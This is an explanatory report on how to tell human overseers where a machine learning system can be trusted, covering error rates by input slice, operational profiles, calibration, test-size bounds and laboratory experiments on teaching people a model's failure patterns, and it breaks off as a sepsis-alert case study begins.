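# Telling human overseers where a machine learning system can be trusted

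## What a reliability statement says and what an overseer does with it

Human oversight of machine learning means that a person or body, the overseer, remains able to accept, check, override, restrict or withdraw a system whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. The overseer may be a radiologist who reads a scan alongside a model's output, a hospital manager who chooses the wards on which an alert runs, or a regulator who can take a product off the market. None of them can check every output carefully, so they have to decide where to trust the system.

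Overseers can make two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance is accepting outputs they should have rejected. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in the research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, warned that people who cannot tell when to trust a model and when to override it may defer to it too much. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other available evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. Under-reliance is rejecting outputs they should have accepted. A single fault can produce both mistakes. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe an invented case in which software recommends landing sequences that an air traffic controller has no time to understand. The controller may learn to ignore the recommendations, or may follow them anyway.

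To do better, overseers first need a failure characterisation, which is a finding about when, how often, how and how badly a system fails. Larwood and colleagues list the questions an analyst can ask: how often the output is acceptable, whether the bad outputs share a pattern, whether the same input gives the same output twice, how much a small change in the input changes the output, how the system handles and reports uncertainty, and what happens near the edge of the conditions it was built for. A reliability statement is a claim made to an overseer about how well the system performs a given task under given conditions.

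Adding up known failures does not yield a reliability statement, because some failures occur far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2. Testers who hunt for faults rightly choose difficult and suspicious inputs, but the share of those inputs that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate users will see unless the testers reweight it to reflect actual use.

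### What a usable statement contains

Software engineers worked out the form of reliability statements decades ago. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) wanted a tester to be able to claim, at a stated level of confidence, that a program had at least a 0.995 probability of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without failure in a defined environment. Zhao applies the same form to large language models, using the example of an assistant that answers customers' billing questions, with numbers invented to show the logic.

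| What the statement names | The billing assistant |
|---|---|
| Task | One billing dispute in one conversation, which ends in an answer, a referral, abandonment or a turn limit |
| Conditions | A defined customer population with its usual mix of disputes; the assistant reads approved documents and cannot change accounts |
| Error rate and its uncertainty | Estimate 1.8%; 95% upper confidence bound 2.9% |
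| Kind and severity of error | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account data, or a false report that the dispute is settled |
| System version | One fixed combination of model, prompt, document retrieval, filters and permissions, with a review date |
| Action supported | Accept the service only if the upper bound lies below 2.5% |

The upper bound allows for luck in the sampling. A tester who computes such bounds correctly will set them above the true rate 95 times in 100. Here the estimate meets the 2.5% limit but the bound does not, so the evidence does not support accepting the assistant, though it does not prove the assistant too unreliable either. By a rough calculation, if the true rate is 1.8%, testers would need over a thousand independent conversations to bring the bound under the limit.

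Leaving out any of these items can mislead. The most basic omission is giving an error count without a denominator. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) reanalysed the disengagements (exits from autonomous mode, not crashes) that companies testing self-driving cars reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate was about seven times as high, at 0.593 per thousand miles compared with Waymo's 0.083.

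Severity matters because an overseer cares about harm. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They note that for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions, most failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. The average from a modest test may include none of the catastrophic failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates reliability from safety because a reliable system can still be unsafe if its rare failures are disastrous, and a system can fail often and be safe if its failures are always harmless.

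A reliability statement should specify the system's version because the evidence may not still hold after a change. Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change of prompt, model, tool or policy and to retest the parts it affects. The statement should also specify the task and the conditions. *Tutorial*, an overview of safe and reliable machine learning (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), lists poor reporting as a separate cause of failure because it often leads people to use a model for something other than its intended purpose.

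### The operational profile

Conditions are the hardest item to specify. Sometimes a developer can describe them as a boundary. Car makers do this with the operational design domain, which sets out the roads, speeds and weather for which they build an automated driving function. But two users who stay inside the boundary can still encounter failures at different rates, because one gives the system harder cases.

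Engineers capture this with the operational profile, which records how often each kind of input occurs in a deployment setting, that is, among a particular set of places, users, inputs and consequences. A slice is a describable subgroup of inputs, such as night-time images, for which testers measure performance separately. If slice *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the inputs and the system errs on a fraction *e*ₖ of that slice, then

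overall error rate = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + … + *p*ₖ*e*ₖ

Testing the system gives its error rate on each kind of case, and the setting determines how common each kind is. Any overall error rate therefore depends on the setting as well as the system.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, computed this sum for a small classifier that sorts points in a square. They divided the square into 250 by 250 cells and estimated an error rate for each. The overall rate was 0.30% with every cell weighted equally, and 0.49% with each cell weighted by how often points land in it, because points are concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where the mistakes happen. The gap can be far larger. In an evaluation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that Zhao cites, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored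 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user should expect about 84% correct answers if four in five of their questions resemble the easier set and the rest resemble the harder one, but about 62% if the proportions are reversed.

The effect is starkest in detection systems. Suppose a detector alerts on 80% of the cases it should find and wrongly on 5% of the rest. The share of its alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value, depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is in the population examined. At a base rate of 20%, the positive predictive value is 80%. At a base rate of 1%, the same detector has a positive predictive value of about 14%, so about six in seven alerts are false. Operators can move the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert, but with a given detector this trades missed cases against false alerts.

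Someone has to estimate the profile, and test sets are a poor guide to it. Dong and colleagues point out that developers normally collect training data in balanced proportions so that the system performs well on every category. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) instead starts from a log of actual use, sorted into groups by features that predict difficulty, and adds a margin of uncertainty for short logs. Use also changes over time. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes that operators of autonomous vehicles keep counting inputs after release and pool the counts from all their vehicles, since one vehicle alone would update the profile too slowly.

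Even a perfect profile predicts performance in a new setting only if the error rate within each slice stays the same, and it may not. Saria and Subbaswamy describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays well at the hospital that supplied its training data and significantly worse at two other hospital networks. A different mix of patients might account for some of the drop. If the model had also learned patterns specific to the first hospital, reweighting its old results for the new mix would not have predicted the full drop. Slices can also be too coarse. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points.

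### When checking pays

Suppose a system errs on 5% of ordinary inputs and on 30% of hard ones. In setting A, 80% of inputs are ordinary, so the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. In setting B, only 40% are ordinary, so the rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%.

Each check by the overseer incurs a loss of 1 and catches 80% of errors. Each uncaught error incurs a loss of 10. For an output with error probability *e*, the expected loss is 10*e* if the overseer accepts it unchecked and 1 + 0.2 × 10*e* = 1 + 2*e* if the overseer checks it. Checking has the lower expected loss when 10*e* exceeds 1 + 2*e*, or when *e* is above 12.5%. The error probability is well below 12.5% for ordinary inputs and well above it for hard ones.

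| Expected cost per case | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Check everything | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Check only hard inputs | 0.72 | 1.16 |

An overseer who is given only the 10% error rate that testers measured in setting A checks nothing, because 10% is below the 12.5% threshold. In A this costs 1.00 per case, when 0.72 was possible. An overseer in B who relies on the same figure also checks nothing, at a cost of 2.00 per case, when 1.16 was possible. Measuring the error rate in B would give 20%, which would lead the overseer to check everything and reduce the cost to 1.40. Only the breakdown by kind of input would save the remaining 0.24 per case.

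Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the check as much as on the system. It is worthwhile when the error rate, multiplied by the share of errors that checks catch and by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of a check. If reviewers caught only 30% of errors on hard inputs, the error rate above which checking those inputs is worthwhile would rise from 12.5% to 33%. Checking them would then no longer be worth the effort, even though the system fails on nearly a third of them. This worry is realistic, since Zhao cites a study of language models in which human participants overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. An overseer whose reviewers miss that many errors needs a better check or should keep hard inputs away from the system.

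The overseer must also recognise a hard input when it arrives. A plain description of where the model goes wrong is sometimes enough, if people can apply it. Otherwise, the overseer may have to rely on the system's stated confidence.

### Calibration and discrimination

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Hendrycks and colleagues explain it with weather forecasts. When a perfectly calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct outputs from wrong ones.

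A system can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Suppose the system in the previous example gives every output in setting A a confidence of 90%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 are correct, so the stated confidence matches the success rate. But the 100 wrong outputs have the same score as the 900 correct ones, so the overseer again has only a single figure and checks nothing.

Suppose it instead attaches 95% to ordinary inputs and 70% to hard ones. Calibration is still perfect, but the 200 outputs with the lower score now contain 60 of the 100 errors, and an overseer who checks just those reaches the cost of 0.72. If we pick one correct and one wrong output at random, the correct one has the higher score 72% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% under the uniform 90%. The two-level scores also remain accurate for their slices in setting B, where a uniform 90% is badly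 overconfident because only 80% of the outputs are right.

A system can also discriminate well without being calibrated. If it gave 99% to ordinary inputs and 90% to hard ones, the ranking would be just as good but the numbers would be wrong. An overseer who took them at face value would estimate a 10% error rate on hard inputs, below the 12.5% line, and would skip the checks that are worth making. Pan and colleagues therefore ask for measures of both discrimination and calibration wherever a confidence threshold determines whether a system acts, abstains or passes a case to a person. Both are measured on particular data, and Hendrycks and colleagues considered calibration a greater challenge on inputs unlike the training data.

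### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose testers run *n* trials and see no failures. The true failure rate *p* may still be above zero, because a system with a small *p* will often pass. The chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance equals 0.05. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean trials therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, while a claim that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If the system fails once in *n* trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

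The bound holds only for the profile from which the testers drew their trials. Suppose a system never errs on ordinary inputs but errs on 5% of hard ones. It fails 1% of the time in setting A, so it has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 300 trials there without a failure. In setting B it fails 3% of the time. Testers who have seen 300 clean trials in A can therefore claim "below 1%" for A but cannot rule out 3% for B, because only about 60 of those trials involved hard inputs.

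The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Zhao cautions that this assumption needs separate justification, because conversations share users, documents and system state. If the 300 trials were 30 situations, each repeated ten times with the same outcome, the bound would be 3/30, or 10%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each begin in a fresh session, and exclude agents whose earlier steps affect later ones. Researchers have proposed additional measures for agents, such as whether repeated runs of one task all succeed.

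A buyer can accept software that has failed during testing. Musa and Ackerman describe an acceptance chart on which the buyer plots each failure against the running time so far, using test inputs drawn from a profile that buyer and supplier have agreed on. In their example, the limit is 0.1 failures per processor hour. Testing continues after failures at 8 and 16 hours, but a third has not occurred by about 60 hours, so the buyer can accept the software. They also suggest choosing the limit by cost, since a stricter limit makes testing more expensive but reduces the cost of failures after release.

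### Three levels of decision

Overseers use reliability statements for decisions of different sizes, and a statement that serves one may be useless for another.

The smallest decision an overseer makes is whether to accept one output. An overall error rate helps little here, because the overseer needs information that varies from case to case. This can be either the error rate for a slice of the data that the case clearly belongs to, or a confidence score that tends to be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones. Saria and Subbaswamy describe automatic audits of single predictions. These check whether the training data contained similar cases and whether the model was accurate on them, and reject the output if the results are poor.

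A manager, rather than the person at the screen, usually decides how much supervision a stream of outputs should get. The manager needs to know the error rate and severity for each slice, the local operational profile, the cost of each check and the share of errors that checks catch in practice. The table of costs above illustrates this kind of decision. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early use of a system to tasks in which a person confirms the result, and holding back irreversible actions until field experience shows that the controls work.

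Whether to deploy the system at all depends on the alternative. Suppose that people working without it would cost 1.00 per case, including their own mistakes, on either kind of input. Deployment then makes sense in setting A, where the system with checks on hard inputs costs 0.72, but not in B, where even the best checking policy costs 1.16. But an overseer who knows the error rate for each kind of input can instead give the system only the ordinary inputs, unchecked, and leave the hard ones to people. That costs 0.60 per case in A and 0.80 in B, less than any other arrangement in either setting.

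## Experiments that tell people where a model fails

An overseer who wants to check only the hard inputs, or to keep them away from the system, has to recognise them. Researchers have tested in laboratory experiments whether people can learn to do this, either from experience with a system or from a description of where it fails.

### Failures that people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied which failures are easy for people to learn. They call the line between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong the error boundary. An error boundary is parsimonious if a short rule describes it, so "errs on small circles" is more parsimonious than "errs on small circles and on red squares". A boundary is stochastic if the rule holds only some of the time.

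They tested both properties in a game. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, inspected objects on an assembly line. A program named Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective, and the participant either accepted the recommendation or pressed a button that computed the correct answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers had decided at random which objects counted as defective, so participants could not judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred. Accepting earns more on average than pressing the button if Marvin's chance of error is below 20%, a threshold of the same kind as the 12.5% in the earlier check-or-accept calculation.

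People did learn where Marvin failed, but one kind of case at a time. In one game, Marvin erred on all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, one participant began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. The participant then learned about the blue ones separately, made another mistake on a red one, and only after that treated all small circles the same way. Most of this participant's wrong decisions came in about the first 45 rounds.

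Participants earned less when the rule had two parts instead of one, and generally less when the objects had more visible features. They still improved over time when Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects inside the rule and never outside it. But when it erred on 85% of the objects inside the rule and 15% of those outside, the share of good decisions stayed near one half throughout. The payoffs may explain part of this. At a 15% error rate, accepting earns an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so even a participant who had worked out the rule had little to gain from using it. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to exclude careless ones, so the results describe people who did fairly well.

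Bansal and colleagues conclude that a developer should sometimes prefer a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier for people to learn. Seven years later, evidence on this point is still limited. *Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors conference paper published in July 2026, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

### How software finds groups of failures

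Developers have to find out for themselves where a real model fails, without being given a rule like "small circles". They can compare error rates across labels already in the data, such as the weather in a photograph or the subject of a question. If the failures do not follow any of these labels, developers can use slice discovery, in which software searches for groups of similar inputs with unusually many errors.

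Slice discovery usually starts with a neural network that turns each input into a list of numbers, or embedding. Inputs with similar content get similar numbers, so they lie close together when the numbers are used as coordinates. If a classifier errs on blurred night-time images, those images may form a cluster even though nobody has labelled any image as blurred. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to look for errors among these points. Domino uses a specialised Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and spread. SEAL assigns each point to the nearest of several centres and then has a language model describe each cluster.

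A cluster of points can help a person judge the next image only if someone describes in words what the inputs in the cluster have in common and people can apply that description.

### Telling people the error rate of a group

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether accurate descriptions of a model's behaviour help people. It did not study how to discover that behaviour. In the paper, a behaviour description is a statement of how a model performs on a describable group of inputs, for example that it is 20% accurate for this type of image. In this report's terms, that is a reliability statement about one slice.

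The researchers recruited 225 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them among three tasks. Within each task, about a third worked without AI, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers together with descriptions. The AI was simulated, which let the researchers set its accuracy exactly. Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items (95%), two of the five items from one weak group (40%), and one of the five from another weak group (20%). Participants with descriptions saw one whenever an item belonged to a weak group.

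| Task | Weak groups | Overall accuracy with AI and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher than without AI; no significant difference from AI alone |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference between any conditions |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher than without AI; no significant difference from AI alone |

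The gain over working without AI was between 6 and 22 percentage points for reviews and between 0 and 16 for birds (95% confidence intervals). However, people with descriptions did not do significantly better overall in any task than people who saw only the AI's answers. The experiment therefore shows that an AI with descriptions can be better than no AI, but not that the descriptions improve overall accuracy. With only about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the descriptions.

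The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people without AI, because they followed its mistakes. People who also saw the descriptions did as well as those without AI. They could already tell the two birds apart, and the warning was enough to make them rely on their own judgment. On satellite images, people needed no warning, since they were right about 90% of the time unaided and noticed the AI's mistakes themselves.

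On reviews, the descriptions brought no significant improvement in either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know what to do with the warning. Yet each review was either truthful or fake, so a participant who read that the AI was 20% accurate could have chosen the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. Participants would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%, if they had followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answers in the weak groups. Those with descriptions scored below the 73% they would have reached by copying the AI every time. People who are given an accurate description of a weak group may not work out how to act on it, even when doing so takes only simple arithmetic.

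Most of the gain on reviews came from the 20 ordinary items, which had no descriptions. Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw its answers were about 14 points more accurate on these items, and those who also saw descriptions were about 21 points more accurate, judging by the midpoints of the reported intervals. Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to greater reliance, because people who know where the errors are see the rest of the output as more dependable. The greater reliance helped because the AI was 95% accurate on these items. The experiment did not include a third weak group that nobody had described. If it had, the same increase in reliance would have led people to accept more of the AI's errors in that group.

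The mix of items also makes the descriptions look more useful than they might be in practice. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the items they saw. Given its accuracy on each group, the AI would be 90% accurate overall only if about one item in thirteen came from a group where it is weak, and in the experiment one in three did. With the more realistic mix, people would have had about a quarter as many chances to correct the AI in a weak group.

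### Lessons written by an algorithm

Mozannar and colleagues wanted to automate the whole process, from finding failures to teaching people about them. In an earlier experiment, members of the team had shown participants examples of a model's strengths and weaknesses and asked them to describe the pattern. Only half described it accurately, but that half did significantly better at the task. The new algorithm, IntegrAI, writes the descriptions for them. It looks for places where people rely on the AI wrongly, which may not be where the AI errs most. The process has five steps.

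1. The researchers record how people behave without training. Participants do the task alone and then with the AI's answers available, which shows where people err and when they use the AI.
2. A neural network embeds each input, so that similar inputs lie close together.
3. The algorithm searches for a region of this space, and for a rule (use the AI or ignore it), that would most reduce people's errors. Suppose people now get 30 of the 100 images in a region wrong but would get only 12 wrong if they always used the AI there. The rule "use the AI" then has a gain of 18. A region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same rule must suit most of the inputs in it. After finding one region the algorithm looks for the next.
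4. A language model describes the region in words, from 15 examples inside it and five outside. The algorithm then looks for counterexamples: the input outside the region that best fits the description, and the input inside that fits it worst. The language model rewrites the description with these in view, and the cycle repeats.
5. People take lessons on the regions before they start work. Such training in a system's strengths and weaknesses is called onboarding.

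The counterexamples matter because a first description tends to be too broad. For a region of images that showed empty highways at night, the language model first described highways at night in various kinds of weather. It missed the absence of traffic because captions rarely mention that there are no cars. The algorithm then found an image of a busy city street at night that resembled the description but lay outside the region, and a later description specified an uncongested highway.

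In each lesson, the user answers one example while seeing the AI's output, then learns whether their own answer and the AI's were right. Next, the user sees the description of the region, the rule, the accuracy of people and of the AI there, and a gallery of more examples. At the end, the user repeats the lessons they got wrong.

Before running the experiment, the researchers tested whether IntegrAI could find weaknesses they had planted in simulated data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 on road images and 0.17 on exam questions. Domino, the other method tested, scored 0.05 and 0.11. Neither came close to recovering the planted weaknesses, although rules based on IntegrAI's regions reduced errors on real data.

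The main experiment used two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an object detector. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, which also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. Participants came from the recruitment site Prolific, and each group in the traffic-light task had 50 people. Everyone who had the AI's help, including those who got no training, first saw a card with general facts about the AI, such as its average accuracy.

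| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and recommendations, no onboarding | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI and recommendations, after onboarding | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, onboarding raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. The gain was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.042). People who received onboarding also spent less time on each image, 5.9 seconds instead of 7.8.

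It is less certain that the written descriptions produced the gain. Another group practised with feedback on examples from Domino's regions but saw no descriptions, and reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this group did not do significantly better than people without training, but its 2.2-point difference from the group with full onboarding was not significant either (the standard error was about 1.9). The researchers also chose the examples for these two trained groups in different ways, so the comparison could not have isolated the effect of the descriptions even with more participants.

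Onboarding made no measurable difference on exam questions. The change was −0.6 points, and a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests the true effect could be between about −5 and +4. The researchers suggest that people had little to gain because the AI was much better than they were and often expressed uncertainty in its explanations, which already warned them about individual answers.

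During the task, recommendations appeared next to the AI's answer, showing the rule and description for the region containing the input. People who saw recommendations without onboarding were more accurate on traffic lights (81.4%) and less accurate on exam questions (69.8%), but neither difference was significant after correction. The recommendations also added about six seconds to each exam answer. On the traffic-light task, people who had both onboarding and recommendations used the AI's answer on 67% of images, compared with 26% after onboarding alone. Their accuracy was 79.9%, close to the AI's own 79.0%, as expected when people follow the AI most of the time.

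### Which failure patterns are worth teaching

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) considers three explanations for the failure on exam questions: the model's errors might be too scattered to teach, the software might have described them badly, or the experiment might have measured the wrong thing.

To decide whether a group of inputs is worth a lesson, they define two quantities:

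coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 1,000 maths questions and gets 200 wrong. The two groups in this invented example overlap.

| Group | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | 60 | 30 | 15% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Problems with several steps | 450 | 150 | 75% | 0.33 | 25% |
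| All questions | 800 | 200 | 100% | 0.25 | 20% |

A warning about multi-step problems covers most of the errors, but the error rate on those problems is barely above average, and a user who follows the warning loses three right answers for each wrong one avoided. A warning about linear equations is more precise but covers only 15% of the errors. Coverage also depends on the operational profile, the mix of problems a user gives the model, so the second warning will prevent few errors for a user whose work contains few linear equations.

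Stringham and colleagues counted a group of questions as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. They grouped the questions by labels that people had already attached, such as the school subject. On the health questions in MMLU, two subjects passed the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and covered 36.7% of its errors. All five maths subjects passed, so they covered every maths error. The errors were concentrated enough to teach, but the maths result supports a lesson about maths in general and does not help a user choose between one maths question and another.

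They then tested whether software could find the same groups without access to the labels. A language model scored how closely each generated description matched a known pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one, and its scores agreed closely with a person's. In a simple method that worked fairly well, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, all the questions the tested model had answered wrongly and asked what they had in common. The method's average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 across seven combinations of model and question set. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25. The researchers judged that a description scoring 4 is generally detailed enough to teach, while one scoring 3 often omits something important and can mislead.

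These scores measure only whether a method finds the known patterns and do not penalise it for adding false ones. False warnings can do harm too, because people who obey them stop using the model where it works. The researchers also told IntegrAI how many patterns to look for, which a developer with a new model would not know.

### A test of whether people can anticipate errors

That left the third explanation. Mozannar and colleagues had measured team accuracy, the share of questions that people answered correctly with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues instead measured how well people anticipated the AI's failures, by asking them whether they would use the AI for each question, would not use it, or were uncertain. Twenty people judged 20 questions this way, took lessons on the AI's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. The lessons used the descriptions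 IntegrAI had produced for the earlier experiment.

Eighteen of the 20 improved. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual convention, with a *p*-value of 0.0009. People without graduate training in computer science gained 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those with it gained 0.11.

The design leaves several other explanations open. Without a control group, we don't know how much people would have improved by thinking about the same questions twice, or after lessons unrelated to the model's failures. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends through their own network. They did this because many answers in a pilot with six paid participants from Prolific were nonsensical or ignored the instructions. But friends and colleagues of the researchers may have tried harder to apply the lessons than other users would.

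The scoring also favours the lessons. Each test included five questions that matched none of the descriptions, where the right response was to recognise that no description applied. Nobody could have done this before reading the descriptions, and the average score on these questions rose from 0.00 to 0.63. If they made up a quarter of the test, as the design implies, they alone added about 0.16 to the overall average. The total gain was between 0.11 and 0.20. Much of the reported improvement may therefore come from the scoring, and only a smaller part from a better sense of when the model fails.

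The results by subject give a clearer picture of what people learned.

| Subject | Score before lessons | Score after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The descriptions mentioned all but one of the subjects on which people improved, and none of the four on which they got worse. People probably got worse on moral scenarios because they had learned that the model does well on questions related to sociology and took moral scenarios to be such questions. They predicted failure on 16 of the moral scenarios questions before the lessons and on three afterwards. Repeating the test would be unlikely to produce this pattern by itself, so the lessons did change people's predictions. But on moral scenarios,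 people became willing to use the model where they had been right to doubt it. A lesson about where a model succeeds can create over-reliance if its wording lets people apply it to other inputs.

The experiment also weakens the researchers' suspicion that IntegrAI's imprecise descriptions contributed to the earlier failure on exam questions. They taught those same descriptions in this experiment and report a large gain. If that gain is real, the descriptions were good enough to teach people something, and the lack of any gain in team accuracy needs another explanation.

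### Team accuracy or anticipation of failure

The argument against using team accuracy as a measure is that it depends on both what people have learned about the model and whether they can act on it. Suppose the model gets 40% of the questions in some subject right, and so does a user who answers alone. Even if the user learns that the model is weak and ignores it every time, team accuracy will stay at 40% in that subject. Stringham and colleagues argue that the learning would show up in a measure of how well the user anticipates the model's failures, but not in team accuracy.

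What team accuracy can gain from a lesson is roughly the product of three numbers:

gain = share of inputs in the weak group × share of those on which people stop using the AI × (accuracy of the alternative − accuracy of the AI)

The last factor explains much of the difference between tasks. People could identify woodpeckers, so a warning helped them. They could already see what was in a satellite image, so they learned nothing new from a warning. On exam questions they were right 53% of the time and the AI 73%, so ignoring the AI would often have led to a worse answer. Outside the laboratory, users may have better alternatives than their own guess, such as asking a colleague, looking up the answer or postponing the decision. If someone who was right 90% of the time could take over the questions in the weak subject, the same lesson would raise accuracy on those questions by 50 percentage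 points. An experiment without such alternatives will underestimate the lesson's value to an organisation that has them.

But measuring how well people anticipate failures is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. Someone who predicts failure on every question will anticipate all the failures and make no use of the model. The measure also treats all mistakes alike, although wrongly accepting an answer can do far more harm than wrongly rejecting one. And people who understand a system better do not necessarily supervise it better. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read about how the assistant works understood it better and found it more usable than those who had read about what it does, but their letters had more grammatical errors. This evidence is only indirect,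 because neither description taught people about failures, but it shows that better understanding can accompany worse results.

For an overseer deciding whether to pay for onboarding, improved accuracy matters more than people's ability to anticipate the model's failures, but anticipation helps with diagnosis. If people cannot anticipate failures after the lessons, the lessons need work. If they can but accuracy does not improve, they either lack a better alternative to the model or do not act on what they know. In the fake-review task, for example, everyone given descriptions knew when the AI was usually wrong, but few seem to have acted on that knowledge. An experiment could measure anticipation, reliance and accuracy together if it gave people a realistic alternative, tested them on new questions and compared them with a control group.

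The experiment would also need to be large. Suppose the AI performs poorly on 10% of inputs, and the alternative is 20 points more accurate on them. Even if everyone stops using the AI for those inputs, team accuracy rises by only 2 points. In the traffic-light experiment, with 50 people in each condition, a difference had to be almost 4 points to be statistically significant, even before correction for multiple comparisons, so experiments of that size can detect only unusually large benefits.

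### Stronger models and professional users

None of these four lines of work tested professionals on their own tasks. Most participants were paid crowdworkers with no special knowledge of fake reviews or birds, and their mistakes did no real harm. Cabrera and colleagues expect that experts might notice more of an AI's failures on their own and pay less attention to descriptions. Experts are also more likely to have a good alternative to the AI's answer, so by the formula above a warning would be worth more to them.

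The systems were old or artificial too: a game, a simulation, an object detector from 2015 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The lessons worth teaching change when the model improves. Stringham and colleagues compared language models on 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill each requires. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five skills had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it covered 11.2%. (Both counts leave out one skill with an accuracy of 0%.) A GPT-4o user who learned this lesson perfectly would still have no warning of almost 90% of the model's errors. Lower thresholds would catch more errors, but each extra warning would lead the user to reject more right answers and give them one more thing to remember.

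Lessons about where a model fails also go out of date when the model changes. Bansal and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that an update to a more accurate model can make a team perform worse if the new model errs on inputs where people have learned to trust the old one. An update can also make old warnings unnecessary. Of the five warnings a user might have learned about GPT-3.5-turbo's maths, at most one would still meet the same threshold for GPT-4o, and a user who kept following the other four would reject answers that are usually right.

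## A sepsis alert in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals run software that monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released one such tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold, a nurse or doctor receives an alert and has to decide how to respond.

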